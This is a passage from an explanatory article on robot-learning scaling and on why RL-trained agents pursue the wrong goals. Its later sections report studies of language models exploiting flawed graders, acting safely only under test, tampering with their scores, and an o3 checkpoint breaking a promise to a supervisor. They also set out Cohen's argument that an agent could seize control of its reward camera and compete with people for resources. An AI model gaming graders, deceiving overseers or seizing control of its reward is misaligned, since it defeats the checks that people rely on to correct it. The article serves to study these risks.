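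If GEN-1 succeeded on exactly 99% of attempts, it would have a 13% chance of servicing 200 vacuums in a row and almost no chance of packing 1,800 blocks in a row. So its real success rate at packing blocks must have been well above 99%.

### Eight times the data

Figure also tested whether more Index data would keep helping. It pretrained four models of the same size on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times as much data, with each smaller set contained in the next. It then fine-tuned all four on the same task data and measured how well they predicted robot actions in recordings kept out of training. The prediction error fell smoothly with each doubling of the pretraining data.

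Before training its largest model, Figure used the smaller ones to forecast that model's error. The forecast was off by 0.54% of the total change in error between the smallest and largest models. If the error had fallen by 0.1, the forecast would have been off by about 0.0005.

The forecast was very accurate, and making it in advance is the right way to test a scaling law. But it went only one doubling beyond the data it was based on, while Zheng and colleagues' forecasts for Craftax went up to 100 times the compute. The experiment also kept model size fixed, so it provides no evidence that a larger model would do better, as Tencent Technology points out.

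More importantly, the forecast was for prediction error, not finished chores. Figure measured chores only with full pretraining and with none, so its results don't show how performance changed in between. The rise from 8% to 56% might have come mostly from the first small share of the data, or it might have been speeding up at the end. Running the 30-home test on all four models would have shown which, and would have been much more useful to anyone trying to guess when such a robot will be ready to sell.

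Fox reports that Figure has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing, which could grow to more than $6 billion, and will have access to as many as 100,000 NVIDIA processors from the second half of 2027.

### Zhao and Ensslen against the 56%

Other roboticists quickly objected. 极客公园 (GeekPark, 2026), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, describes two of the critics.

Tony Zhao runs Sunday Robotics, which is also developing a home robot. He wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability, and pointed out that the robot fails almost half the time. A home may contain glassware, children and pets, so a robot that usually manages a chore may still need someone to watch it, which would remove much of the reason for having one.

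Sunday's model, ACT-2, folded clothes in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. At 99.1% per garment, ACT-2 would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure's towels. Figure's stricter scoring therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Differences in the setting and the items could explain more.

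Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon who now works on humanoids, went further. He praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said they prove that imitation learning doesn't generalize. He defines generalizing as working every time in a new place, so a robot that fails 44% of the time doesn't generalize.

Zhao's objection is hard to answer, but Ensslen's definition combines two causes of failure. A robot might fail in a new home because the home is new, or because folding four towels is difficult anywhere. Only the first kind of failure counts against generalization. To tell them apart, Figure would have to run the same chores in homes where the robot had trained. The closest evidence is a comparison with Helix 02 on one chore. Helix 02 had learned from data collected in the place where Figure tested it, and Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate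 in new places with half as much task data. This suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from the chores themselves.

As GeekPark interprets Figure's opposing view, the 44% reflects too little data, too small a model and too little computing power, so the success rate should rise as all three grow.

As a rough estimate from the toy example, halving the failures per toy from 6.3% to about 3.2% would raise the success rate for the whole room from 40% to 64%. A second halving would raise it to 80% and a third to about 89%. These rapid early gains support Figure's optimism. But at the average exponent in Sartor and Thompson's survey, each halving needs about 12 times as much data, and three would need about 1,700 times as much. Larger models would reduce that figure, and Figure's own exponent may be better than average, but more human data alone still looks like a slow way to reach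 the reliability Zhao is asking for.

GEN-1 reached that point faster on simpler tasks, with less than twice GEN-0's data and various other changes, including RL. That supports a weaker version of Ensslen's argument. Imitation can transfer a skill to new homes, but a reliable product will probably need more than imitation.

### Vedder's case for practice in simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues that robot models are missing RL and will follow the same path as language models. By his account, developers first trained language models to imitate as much web text as they could collect. From about 2023 they selected their data more carefully and paid people to write good examples. Since 2024 they have added RL, which now takes up most of their training compute. He places robot learning today between the first two stages,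 where researchers know plenty about methods but have no equivalent of the web to learn from.

His argument depends on imitation failing to teach models to express uncertainty and correct their mistakes. A language model trained only to predict text does better, on average, with a confident guess than with "I don't know", because the guess looks more like the right answer. It also tends to build on its earlier mistakes as if they were correct. RL lets the model work through a whole problem before scoring the result, so a model that corrects a mistake scores higher than one that carries on.

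Similarly, if a robot policy cloned from human demonstrations misses a towel, it may continue the folding motions anyway, because the people in its data rarely missed. A reward that depends on whether the towel ends up folded can train the policy to check that it has grasped the towel.

One way robot developers already deal with such mistakes is to let the robot work and have people show it what to do when it goes wrong. The better guarantee for imitation that Levine and colleagues describe relies on this approach. Vedder considers it impractical to do this for every new task. He expects the winning method to be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which developers build a simulation from a real setting, let the robot practice there by RL, and put the improved policy back on the real robot.

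System 0 shows that RL in simulation can already teach a humanoid to control its body, but chores are harder to simulate. Walking depends mainly on the robot's own weight and its contact with the floor, while folding a towel depends on how a particular cloth bends, slides and bunches up. A policy could learn to exploit errors in the simulated cloth and then fail with a real one. Practice on real robots avoids this problem, and *Learning While Deploying* describes one system that does it across a fleet, but real practice is slow. Vedder has a good case that RL will follow imitation, but his confidence that it will happen mostly in simulation is harder to justify on present evidence.

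General-purpose models may also take over part of this work. Vedder reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without further training, which he calls a step change from earlier vision-language models. He describes it as the first public model of this kind whose pretraining included first-person recordings of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots. Its success supports the view that physical data matter, but it also suggests that a company need not build a separate robot model to use them.

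According to GeekPark, GPT-6 has already changed what some roboticists mean by generalization. They were less impressed by its speed or steadiness than by how it handled a task it hadn't trained for. It worked out the goal, tried something and corrected itself. By that standard, a model that needs separate training for towels, toys and beds looks limited, even if it folds towels better. A fair comparison would put both kinds of model in the same unfamiliar homes and count the chores each finishes.

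If RL becomes the next stage, developers will need to define a reward for each chore. Figure scores tidying as a success if all the toys are in the basket within the time limit. That rule would be easy to use as a reward, but it doesn't penalize knocking over a lamp along the way. A robot trained to maximize it would have no reason to avoid the lamp unless hitting it slowed the robot down.

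## CoinRun and flawed rewards: capable agents with the wrong goal

Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward developers measure and the result they want. For example, a reward might count toys in a basket but leave out a broken lamp.

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is correct. If every toy in training was red, a robot might learn to put red things in the basket. In a new home, it would then collect a red shoe and leave a blue ball on the floor. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. A better scoring rule would save the lamp but wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the rule was already right. Larger networks and broader training may affect the two problems differently.

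### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to jump over obstacles and dodge monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used RL to train an agent to play it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent practiced for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

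The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every level, so the reward did not favor either goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent got the coin 59.1% of the time, but a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.5% of the time, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent was also better at staying alive, which could explain the 3.6-point difference. On one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

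Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. Their own CoinRun agent's score hardly changed, so it had apparently been hitting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so it may have learned a weak attraction to coins.

Instead of learning to go right as a stand-in for getting the coin, the agent might have learned to go to the end wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through, and it did so all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Two parts of the agent had learned different stand-ins, so a developer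 who used the critic's estimates to work out what the agent was pursuing would have been wrong.

### Variety that separates the goals

The 100,000 training levels had different layouts and enemies, which is probably why the agent handled new levels so well, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

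The wrong goal was harder to correct in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Varying the cheese's position slightly around the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the cheese was placed over quite a large area.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why a few informative levels may not be enough. Let α be the share of training levels on which the intended goal and the stand-in require different behavior, and let the most an agent can earn on any level be 1. An agent that always pursues the stand-in then loses at most α on average. Real training never finds a perfect policy, so suppose it stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average. If

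α ≤ ε,

training can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. With moved coins on 1% of levels and training that gets within 2% of the best score, for example, an agent that ignores coins could pass. The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it will. In three small maze games, ordinary RL needed an α of about 10% in two and 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

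The researchers also tested methods that choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent actually earned. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so replaying high-regret levels gives it more practice on the levels that separate the two goals. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods led to the right goal when only 1% of levels separated the goals, but ordinary training did not. One of these methods was related to prioritized level replay, which AdA's developers used to choose practice tasks.

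These methods need levels where the goals lead to different behavior, or a way to create such levels, and a reward that is correct on them. They also need a good estimate of regret. In a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, poor estimates made one of the methods do worse than ordinary training.

### A bad guide

Shah and colleagues took one example from an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a 3D world in an order it wasn't given. During training, a partner often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent still followed and collected repeated penalties. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

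With a bad guide, the agent scored far worse than one that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which hurt its score much less. The bad guide did so much damage because the agent was good at following. Practice with some unreliable partners might have helped, but more practice with reliable ones would not have.

Generalist robot policies can have a similar problem when they learn by imitation from pooled data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces it to datasets that each contain little variety but differ sharply from one another. Suppose one laboratory records only drawer-opening in a white kitchen and another records only cup-lifting on a wooden table. A policy can then infer the task from the background and ignore the instruction. Recording both tasks in both rooms would fix this, but adding a third laboratory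 with its own room and task would not, even though it would make the collection more varied.

### Size and the order of training

There is much less evidence on network size. Shah and colleagues listed the effect of scale as a question for future work, but noted that larger models and more data often make networks more robust in unfamiliar situations.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason for concern. Some agents, such as TD-MPC2, plan by predicting both the results of their actions and the reward that will follow. If such an agent has wrongly learned that corners are rewarding, better predictions of its movements will only make it reach the corner more reliably. Scale could therefore make a wrong goal less likely but more harmful when it occurs. Gato's developers had a related concern that skills could carry over into the wrong context.

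Many generalist agents also train in several stages, and goals from an early stage can survive a later one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to reach objects in mazes. Some were trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and others on a second goal after the first. They then let each agent choose between two objects at a time, most of which it had never been trained to reach.

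The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score per object correctly predicted, in about 90% of cases, which of two objects an agent would reach more often. After training on a second goal, agents still tended to go for features of the first, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the agent learned much less about the second goal's new feature.

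Shape usually mattered more than color in these mazes, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is hard to call that a mistake, since nothing in training had settled whether the goal was the color or the shape. But it suggests that developers can't easily predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

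### Nine flawed rewards

Reward misspecification is easier to study at different scales, because researchers can train agents of several sizes on a reward they know to be flawed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this in four simulations: highway traffic, epidemic policy, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored those agents on the true objective. The largest network in each simulation had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

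| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | True objective as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No reversal |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed used instead of travel time | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No reversal |
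| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth flying | No reversal |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting rewarded instead of points | No reversal |
| Diabetes | Health risk used instead of cost | Fell gradually |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the measured reward but did worse on the true objective.

The clearest example is the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed. The agent controlled some of the cars, including some joining the highway from a ramp. Smaller networks merged these cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped them on the ramp.

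An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose 20 cars are on a two-kilometer stretch and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 60 km/h and take two minutes each. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 80 km/h and take a minute and a half.

| | Car merges | Car stays on the ramp for half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (measured reward) | 60 km/h | 76 km/h |
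| Average travel time (true objective) | 2.0 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

The measured reward improves by about a quarter, but the average trip gets more than 40% longer, and one driver bears nearly all of the increase.

The diabetes result is less clear-cut. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. If a larger network used ten more units a day and prevented one visit every two years, the patient would spend $1,168 more a year on insulin and save $675 a year on visits, a net loss of $493. The researchers counted the diabetes result as a failure because they had defined the true objective as cost, but many patients would pay for the lower risk. The epidemic case is also debatable. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both illness and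 the average level of restrictions low but might have been unpopular. The three traffic cases are better evidence that larger agents can do harm.

### More practice and finer control

Training time also mattered. In Riverraid, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it. Larger networks had shown no such reversal on the same reward, so testing a flawed reward only across network sizes can miss a failure that appears with longer training.

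In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the agent could set a car's acceleration. Finer control left the measured reward about the same but lowered the true score. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the agent better information but also tended to lower the true score slightly.

The measured and true rewards were positively correlated in most of these simulations, so a developer who checked that they usually rose together could have missed the problem. The abrupt changes are particularly difficult for anyone who relies on scaling laws, because a curve fitted to the smaller traffic networks would not have predicted that the next one would block the ramp. Forecasts like those for Craftax predict how well an agent will do on the measure its developers chose, and here that measure kept improving.

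Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks.

The experiment is more a warning than an estimate of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the flaws themselves and the networks were tiny. One of the trusted agents had a single hidden layer of four units.

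### Language models with imperfect graders

More recent work on flawed rewards has mostly used language models, which have learned a lot about tests and graders before RL begins. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes four training environments, each with a different loophole. A model could score well by behaving safely only when it seemed to be under test, by overstating how sure it was of its answers, by satisfying an automatic measure without doing the task well, or by interfering with its own score.

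Models often found these loopholes without being told to look for them. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only that score would have noticed nothing wrong. This behavior carried over to other tasks in limited ways, and it also passed to models trained to imitate the first. Gato learned from recordings of RL-trained specialists, so a generalist built that way could inherit a specialist's exploits without receiving any reward.

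Starting with a capable model can even make RL less likely to find the right behavior. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a classic set of small safety tests into text games with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. RL widened the gap between the two because the models could already earn the visible reward quickly, and they settled on strategies that did so before trying safer ones.

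### Does size help with language models?

Three 2026 studies give different answers.

- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found little effect of size. It trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions with a weak grader. As training went on, the share of newly credited points that a better panel of graders rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. The larger models still gave better answers overall.
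- *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller gaps in stronger models. It compared how well coding agents did on tests they could see and on hidden ones. No model closed the gap completely.
- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) points to training rather than size. Of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one with more RL exploited flaws substantially more often on identical tasks.

These studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Finding a loophole and doing the task honestly both take skill, so a larger model may exploit a grader more when the loophole is hard to spot, and less when its added skill lets it solve the task honestly. SpecBench's gap may also partly reflect weak programming, since a poor program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without any attempt to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer any general effect of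 scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. The rubric study avoids much of this problem by using one model family and the same training setup.

### Some model families pick up the habit faster

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, suggests that the choice of model family can matter more than size. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the graders. It first tried to use RL to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to exploit these flaws. The models learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws.

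The group then fine-tuned models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of exploit, without using any reward, and tested them on the other 13.

| Model | Exploited new flaws when asked to | When not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | About 35% | About 25% |

The two models were about equally able to exploit the graders, but the smaller one, from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family, was at least five times as likely to do it unprompted. A test of only whether models can find flaws would have given them similar scores. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's understanding of how its grader works from its use of that knowledge to cheat. Tuning models to follow instructions appeared to strengthen the understanding, while safety behavior could partly limit the cheating.

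Qwen's resistance could be overcome. EleutherAI prepared a version of the 8-billion-parameter model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), to be prone to exploiting graders. When trained by RL on problems rich in certain flaws, the model came to exploit them almost every time within tens of training steps, but this did not happen when such problems were mixed in with many others.

The mix of training problems therefore matters here as it did in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough to change what the agent learned. Adding environments could dilute the exploitable ones or introduce new loopholes, depending on how carefully each grader is built. It may also favor agents that reason about how their grader works.

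## Whether more varied training makes agents seek reward

An agent trained on one game can score well by learning that game, but an agent trained on thousands of different tasks might learn to work out how each task is scored and do whatever scores well. Researchers call this reward-seeking. He et al. found that training in more environments helped agents with unfamiliar apps and code repositories. If variety also makes reward-seeking easier to learn, the same training could produce agents that aim for the score instead of the intended result.

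*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from exploiting a flawed grader. A model may have learned to skip difficult software tests without reasoning about how it is graded, while a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behavior scores best.

### A camera pointed at a number

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) set out the theoretical case in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn what determines its reward, but all its experience is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads.

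Simplified, the argument has five steps:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will think of both explanations, since people can.
2. It probably has no strong built-in bias against the camera explanation.
3. It can test the two cheaply by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. An agent that understands the value of information will do this.
4. The reward really does come from the camera, so the test succeeds. The agent's best plan is now to control what the camera sees.
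5. An agent with enough ways to affect the world, including talking to people, can probably secure that control. More energy and better defenses would always make it slightly safer, so the agent ends up competing with people for resources. If it is advanced enough, it wins.

The third step depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose useful work earns 0.8 per step, covering the camera would earn 1, and the agent gives the camera explanation a 1% chance. A failed test wastes one step of work, so the expected loss from testing is about 0.8. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 2, so the test is worth doing. With 100 steps left, the expected gain is 0.2, so the agent should keep working.

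Cohen and four other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, later turned this concern into a policy proposal. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, covers long-term planning agents, systems designed to prefer plans that better serve a goal over a long period. The researchers argue that safety tests can't show that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is safe. Testing the agent is dangerous if it has a real chance to escape human control. If it has no such chance and recognizes the situation, it has a reason to behave well during the test. The researchers therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability, and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

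The camera example supports their focus on long-term planning. But many current agents fit the definition poorly, because nobody programmed them to compare long-term plans. If a network learns to plan during training, its developers may not know how far ahead it plans.

The generalists covered so far are also very different from the agent in the argument. Gato learned only by imitating recordings. AdA learned by RL, but it had no way to tamper with its own score in XLand.

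### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputes the assumption that RL produces agents that want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, he argues that reward is better understood as a tool that shapes the network. A common type of RL makes this easy to see. Policy-gradient methods update the network's weights in roughly this way:

change in weights = η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | h).

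Here R is the reward that followed action a, b is the reward the algorithm expected, η sets the size of the update, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely in that situation. If the reward is higher than expected, the action becomes more likely. The reward only scales the update, and the network does not have to receive it as an input or represent it.

Turner gives the example of a robot that earns reward for picking up trash. Training might strengthen a computation like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it", which is triggered by trash and doesn't involve reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a version of this example to explain "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence its actions. If the robot never tries covering its camera, no update makes that action more likely. Even a robot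 that understood that covering its camera would earn reward might avoid doing so, because the resulting updates could stop it from collecting trash.

In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner writes that the idea that RL creates reward maximizers led him to waste thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking.

He is right that training on reward doesn't necessarily make an agent seek reward. The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin, is a clear counterexample. But his argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because training can reinforce working out what the grader checks and doing it, just as it reinforces grabbing the trash. Language models are especially likely to try this because they have learned about graders and tests before RL begins. Agents that plan, such as TD-MPC2, are also closer to the agent Cohen and colleagues describe, because they search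 for actions with a high predicted reward.

So the practical question is when a pattern of this kind will beat the alternatives.

### Four quantities in a toy model

*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, tries to answer this with a deliberately simple mathematical model. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. In each environment,

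expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·l,

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, s is the average reward on those attempts, and l is the average reward on the others. The model has four main ingredients:

- **Propensity** is p, which usually starts very small.
- **Skill** is how well each approach works. The post calls l the local skill because it comes from habits that may work in only one environment. The skill gap is s − l.
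- **Learnability** is how quickly practice improves each skill. An approach gets practice only when the agent uses it, so a rare approach improves slowly.
- **Transfer** is how much a change in one environment carries over to others. Propensity and both skills can each transfer to a different degree.

If reward-seeking attempts earn more reward than other attempts, p rises. But the agent also gets better at the task without reward-seeking, which closes the gap. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score in this model, so the outcome depends on whether reward-seeking becomes common before the agent can score as well without it. If the agent reaches that level while reward-seeking is still rare, training no longer favors reward-seeking.

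In a single environment, reward-seeking can outperform skills specific to that environment if it starts with an advantage that those skills are slow to overcome, or if it starts equal to them and improves much faster. With many environments, how well learning transfers between them also matters.

### A small advantage in ten places

An example with invented numbers and a simpler learning rule shows how variety can determine whether an agent learns to seek reward or learns skills specific to each environment. Suppose an agent reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts, and those attempts succeed 52% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. After 100 rounds of practice in an environment, local skill has raised the success rate of the other attempts there to 52%, so reasoning about the grader no longer gives an advantage. Until then, each round raises the odds of reward-seeking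 by 1% in every environment, whereas local skill doesn't transfer between environments.

The developer has enough computing power for 1,000 rounds and divides them equally:

| Environments | Rounds in each | Total rounds in which reward-seeking has an advantage | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 500 | 200 | 7% |
| 5 | 200 | 500 | 59% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.5% |

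With one environment, the odds rise by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and then stop rising. With ten, they rise by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The advantage is two percentage points in both cases, but it lasts longer with ten environments because the agent keeps meeting tasks where its local skill hasn't caught up. Adding more environments makes no difference here, because the advantage already lasts for the whole run.

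The result depends heavily on how much transfers between environments. If a tenth of each change in propensity carried over to the other environments, ten environments would raise the final share to only about 6%. If local skills also transferred perfectly, practice in any environment would close the gap in all of them, and the share would stay at 2.7% however many environments there were.

*Physics of RL* reports simulations with up to 10,000 different environments. Reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, provided it gave an advantage on average, even if not in every environment, and transferred at least as well as local skills.

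The simulations also produced a scaling law. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to prevail. The relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the number of environments by about the same factor. In this model, if developers keep adding environments, making reward-seeking rare before RL only delays the problem.

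The starting rate is still worth studying because it is one of the few quantities developers can influence before RL begins. Geodesic, a research group, has built another toy model to study how an agent's starting point affects RL. One of its themes is "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which an early advantage tends to grow.

### Objections to the model

The post's author considers several of the assumptions unrealistic. Two examples are that an attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help with reward-seeking. In reality, a coding agent that reasons about its tests still has to write code. The author thinks including this effect would make reward-seeking more likely, because the reward-seeking approach would improve along with ordinary skill at the task.

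One commenter thought the model needed to account for how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking mostly depends on local skill, as in the coding example, an agent might do better by developing that skill than by adding a layer of reasoning. But accounting for difficulty could also favor reward-seeking, because one general skill might be easier to learn than hundreds of local ones. In that case, reward-seeking could become dominant from any starting rate.

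The same commenter pointed out that working in many environments can't be what defines reward-seeking, because arithmetic also works in many environments. This seems to be the most important limitation of the argument, since nothing in its equations is specific to reward.

Planning ahead and checking one's work also help with almost every task, so varied training should strengthen those habits too. If they provide most of the advantage, reward-seeking may add little.

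Another commenter doubted that thinking about reward always helps an agent find good strategies, since an interest in the task itself might make the best approach easier to notice.

The model also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. When a commenter asked about this, the author replied that in a new situation a reward-seeker might behave very badly, or it might behave perfectly well, for example if it reasons about what a good grader would reward there.

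Training could also favor general goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that lead an AI to do whatever training selects for. It compares them with scheming, in which an AI scores well only to protect a long-term goal of its own. Both kinds of motivation apply in every environment, so more varied training could favor either one. But a schemer also has to keep checking whether scoring well still serves its long-term goal. If that extra reasoning is never useful in training, it might fade and leave a plain reward-seeker.

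### From a toy model to measurements

*Physics of RL* proposes testing the model on language models small enough to study closely. Researchers would first use fine-tuning to make reward-seeking fairly common, then train copies on either one environment or many. They would check whether variety lowers the starting rate that reward-seeking needs to become dominant.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to replace arguments about what RL probably encourages with quantities that researchers can compare.

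The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Fixing compute matters because developers who add environments often train the agent more as well, and either change could affect the agent.

Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the framework across different models and RL pipelines, which makes it more credible as an explanation of why a trait spread in a particular run. Confirming the prediction about reward-seeking, however, requires a set of runs that differ only in how varied the training is. The experiments by He and colleagues had a suitable design, since agents with more environments got no more practice overall, but they measured success rates. Adding a measure of reward-seeking to such an experiment would test the claim directly.

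### Giving a model opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and an agent that follows the developer's wishes act the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

The researchers couldn't just state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognize a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, papers and textbook passages, that presented the false claims as established facts.

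Suppose the feature of interest is a list comprehension, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. The procedure is:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions instead of loops.
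4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f),

where f is the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the users instead would have a negative gap.

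Giving two parties opposite preferences rules out some simpler explanations. If the documents mentioned only a grader that liked comprehensions, the model might use more of them because it assumed users liked them too, or because it had read so much about them. With two opposed sets of documents, both copies read about both features, and each has to side with one party.

The researchers also checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy favored. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit graders had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned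 this habit less strongly.

### Successive versions of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. They used checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from different stages of a single RL run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

Researchers measured three style choices on 14 coding evaluations: comprehensions, double quotation marks and code that guards against errors. When the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little.

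Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts in each case:

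| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

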